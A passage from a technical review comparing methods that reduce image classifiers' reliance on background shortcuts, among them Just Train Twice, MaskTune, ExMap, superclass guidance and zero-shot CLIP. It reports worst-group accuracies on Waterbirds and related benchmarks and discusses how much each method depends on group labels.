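Just Train Twice replaces the background labels with a guess about which images have the wrong background. It trains a network in the standard way, collects the training images that the network misclassifies, and adds many copies of them to the training set. It then trains a second network on the enlarged set. If the first network relies on the background, the images it misclassifies will mostly be birds on the wrong background, so the copies should give those images more influence.

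The first round has to end early, since a network that fits every training image leaves no errors to collect. With suitable settings, Liu and colleagues collected errors that included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Those 49 were only 19.1% of the errors, so the total was about 257. Judging by their figures for the other groups, slightly more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving waterbirds in general more influence, though Petryk and colleagues gained almost nothing by weighting the two classes equally.

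Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.6%.

### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a group label for every validation image. *ExMap* lists results with and without those validation labels for Just Train Twice, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. CVaR DRO concentrates on the images with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure uses one biased network to guide the training of another.

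| Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |

Standard training reached 76.8% in the same comparison, so without group labels all three methods did worse than no remedy at all.

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Someone who has labelled those images could train on them directly, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they retrained the last layer.

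### Training sets without mismatched images

Group DRO and Just Train Twice can only change how much weight each training image gets. In Waterbirds-100, the background and the bird predict the label equally well in every training image, so reweighting the images cannot favour the bird over the background.

In the two-cue model, when background and bird always match, the two remaining groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, have the same loss at every step. Their weights therefore stay equal, and group DRO is identical to standard training. Just Train Twice also has no images with mismatched backgrounds to upweight, because any images it misclassifies in its first round have matching backgrounds.

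Spawrious allows a cleaner test. In one setting, each dog breed has its own usual background, but a tenth of its training images show a background that all four breeds share. In the other, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, with no overlap between the pairs. Roder and Schweighofer measured these worst-group accuracies:

| Spawrious version | Standard training | Group DRO |
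|---|---|---|
| Some shared background, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Some shared background, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% |
| Some shared background, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Separate pairs, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% |
| Separate pairs, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% |
| Separate pairs, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% |

Group DRO helped in all three versions with a shared background and in none of the others. On a new set of computer-generated vehicle images with the second structure, standard training reached 9.5% accuracy on the worst group, group DRO reached 4.8%, and background swapping, which uses masks, reached 87.2%.

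*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Just Train Twice) reports results that seem to contradict this. On Waterbirds-100, standard training reached 46.4%, group DRO 56.5% and Just Train Twice 61.3%. However, the validation set contained 599 mismatched images, and much of the gain may come from choosing settings on it. Giving the smaller groups more weight reached 56.4%, almost the same as group DRO. With only two groups left, both methods amount to rebalancing waterbirds and landbirds.

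### MaskTune

MaskTune uses the network's own heatmap in place of an object mask. After standard training, it computes a Grad-CAM-style heatmap for each training image and blacks out every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. It then trains the same network on these altered images for one pass at a low learning rate. Taghanaki and colleagues found that longer training or a higher learning rate made the network forget what it had learned.

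MaskTune resembles the "find another explanation" procedure of Ross and colleagues, but it hides the pixels instead of penalising their gradients. On the cleaned version of Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO. Taghanaki and colleagues used no group labels for training or tuning, so this gain is more relevant to practice than a larger one that depends on them. In a test on digits with a blue square as the shortcut, hiding random areas worked much less well, which shows that the location of the hidden area mattered.

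MaskTune hides whatever the network used, whether or not it was a shortcut. Petryk and colleagues found that even after standard training, the highest heatmap score often falls on the bird. For such images, MaskTune would hide part of the bird and could push the network to rely on the water. It also can't hide a cue that has no location. Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a medical device that slightly changes every pixel value.

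A second use of MaskTune suits ambiguous data better. Taghanaki and colleagues keep both the original network and the retrained one, multiply their probabilities for each class, and give no answer if the highest product is below a threshold. Suppose the original network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for a duck in a forest picture and the retrained one gives it 0.2. The products are 0.18 for "waterbird" and 0.08 for "landbird", both below a threshold of 0.5, so the program would leave the picture to a person. For a simple linear model, they proved that the original and retrained versions agree on a new example only if the hidden feature and the remaining ones are related as they were in training. They tested the method on ordinary image collections but not on Waterbirds, so its value against background shortcuts is unknown.

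### ExMap

To guess the groups, ExMap computes layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps for the validation images and clusters similar ones. If the network relies on the background in some images and on the bird in others, the heatmaps for these two sets of images should fall into different clusters. An existing method, usually last-layer retraining, then uses each combination of cluster and class label as a group.

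On Waterbirds, ExMap with last-layer retraining reached 92.5% accuracy on the worst group, slightly more than retraining with the true group labels (92.1%). An older method that clusters the network's internal features instead of its heatmaps reached 91.7%.

These results are weak evidence of how well ExMap finds the groups. Each class in the Waterbirds validation set has about equal numbers of both backgrounds, so even a random division of each class would produce groups with that balance, and balancing the classes would be enough to balance the true groups. CelebA, the set of celebrity faces, is a better test because its validation images have no such balance. Worst-group accuracy there was 41.1% with standard training, 83.3% with clustered features, 84.4% with ExMap and 86.9% with the true labels. Clustering therefore gave most of the improvement that the true labels gave, but clustering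 heatmaps was only slightly better than clustering internal features. Both methods need some images in which the shortcut fails.

Guessed groups have an advantage when there are several shortcuts. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars in which both the scenery and a nearby object usually match the type of car. With standard training, accuracy fell by 14.2 points when only the object was unusual. After last-layer retraining with labels for the scenery alone, the drop grew to 29.2 points because the network relied more on the object. ExMap reduced it to 9.9 points without labels for either shortcut. When the scenery and the object were both unusual, accuracy still fell by 30.7 points with ExMap, compared with 69.0 for standard training and 14.2 for retraining with labels for both shortcuts. A mask of the car would mark both shortcuts as irrelevant without anyone having to name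 them.

### Superclass guidance

A superclass is a broader category that includes all the classes in a task, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. It specifies what the labels refer to, but not which class an image belongs to.

Liu, Liu and colleagues use the superclass to guide training. They compute CLIP's heatmap for the prompt "a bird", much as GALS does. Their own network condenses each image into 512 numbers and gives each half of them to a separate classifier. Training makes the first classifier's heatmap match CLIP's map of the bird and the second's match the inverse of that map. Another loss term encourages the numbers to vary independently, so that bird and background are easier to separate. At test time, they use only the first classifier.

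A calculation for linear models explains why they discard the second half. Suppose a bird feature determines the label, and a background feature is correlated with the bird feature in training, with correlation ρ, but not at test time. If both features have the same variance, the expected extra error from noise is 2/(1 − ρ²) times as large when the model is fitted to both features as when it is fitted to the bird feature alone. At ρ = 0.95, this factor is about 20.

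With guidance from a single word, worst-group accuracy was 84.4% on Waterbirds-95 and 79.7% on Waterbirds-100. Liu and colleagues trained and tested a similar, standard network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and got 85.6% and 83.0%. The guidance therefore achieved most of what removing the backgrounds did. GALS reached only 55.0% on Waterbirds-100 in the same comparison.

The result on Waterbirds-100 still depended on mismatched images, because Liu and colleagues ended training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. They say this makes the comparison fair and that the method itself needs no group labels. But they do not report how well it performs without them, and the drop for Just Train Twice shows the difference can be large.

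The choice of word also affects accuracy. On Spawrious, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. A language model generated suitable superclasses from the class names, so a person may not have to choose them.

### Large pretrained models

CLIP learned from a vast range of images and captions, so one might expect it to recognise a duck anywhere. Liu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50:

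| Model | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training on the task | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the task | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| Standard training from an ImageNet network | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Superclass guidance | 84.4% | 79.7% |

Fine-tuning (further training on the task's own images) helped CLIP only when the training set had mismatched images. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference between 41.6% and 47.9% must come from the test images, which pair the birds with different backgrounds.

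Roder and Schweighofer tested a much larger version of CLIP without further training, but it did no better, reaching 31.5% on the worst group and only 60.0% on average. The low average suggests that the category names were part of the problem. CLIP did far better on whole images (83.6%) when Rubinstein and colleagues gave it the 200 species names instead. CLIP also did well on Spawrious without further training, reaching 79.6% to 92.4% and beating every specially trained method on three of the six versions. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the strong Spawrious results to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to the lack of a strong link between these breeds and particular backgrounds.

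Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also take instructions. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a model from 2025, whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird and told it to ignore the background. Its accuracy was 70.6% on the worst group and 86.5% on average. Without that instruction, accuracy dropped significantly, though they give no figure. The instruction works much like a superclass, since it specifies in words which part of the image matters. Stronger models have appeared since, so 70.6% is not an upper limit for this approach.

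Some pretrained networks, such as DINOv2, nearly solve Waterbirds-95. Yet DINOv2 still misclassified almost half of the worst group when Fel and colleagues trained it only on images where the bird matched the background. Better pretraining makes the bird easier to recognise, but it doesn't establish whether the label refers to the bird or the background when the two always match.

### What each approach needs

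The table covers the published Waterbirds results and includes background swapping as an example of a method with masks.

| Approach | Information for training | Where it needs mismatched images | Group-labelled validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group label for every image | Training set | Used for tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small balanced set | Retraining set | Often used as the retraining set |
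| Just Train Twice | Class labels | Training set | Used for tuning, with a large loss of accuracy otherwise |
| MaskTune | Class labels | Not required, but nothing else indicates the right cue | Not used |
| ExMap with last-layer retraining | Class labels | Images it clusters | Group labels not used, but the images were balanced |
| Superclass guidance | Class labels, CLIP and a word for the object | Not needed in training | Used to decide when to stop |
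| CLIP or Qwen3-VL without further training | Category names and a suitable prompt | None | Not required |
| Background swapping | Class labels and rough masks for 287 images | Not needed in training | Used for part of the tuning |

Accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable, because the networks, training settings and sometimes the images differ. *ExMap*, for instance, lists MaskTune's 86.4% from the cleaned dataset beside results from the original one. It is safer to compare each method with the baselines in its own paper:

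| Method | Training set | Standard training | Group DRO | Method itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds-95 | 72.6% | 91.4% | 86.0% |
| MaskTune | Waterbirds-95, cleaned | 80.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| ExMap | Waterbirds-95 | 76.8% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| Superclass guidance | Waterbirds-95 | 64.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Superclass guidance | Waterbirds-100 | 46.4% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| Background swapping | Waterbirds-95 | 74.9% | 82.2% | 93.0% |
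| Background swapping | Waterbirds-95 without mismatched images | 33.4% | 27.6% | 92.2% |

On the original Waterbirds-95, group DRO's results vary by nine points between papers, which is more than most of the methods differ from each other. These results therefore give no clear reason to collect masks when the training set contains mismatched images. Without mismatched images, background swapping gained 59 points over standard training and superclass guidance gained 33, while group DRO ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10.
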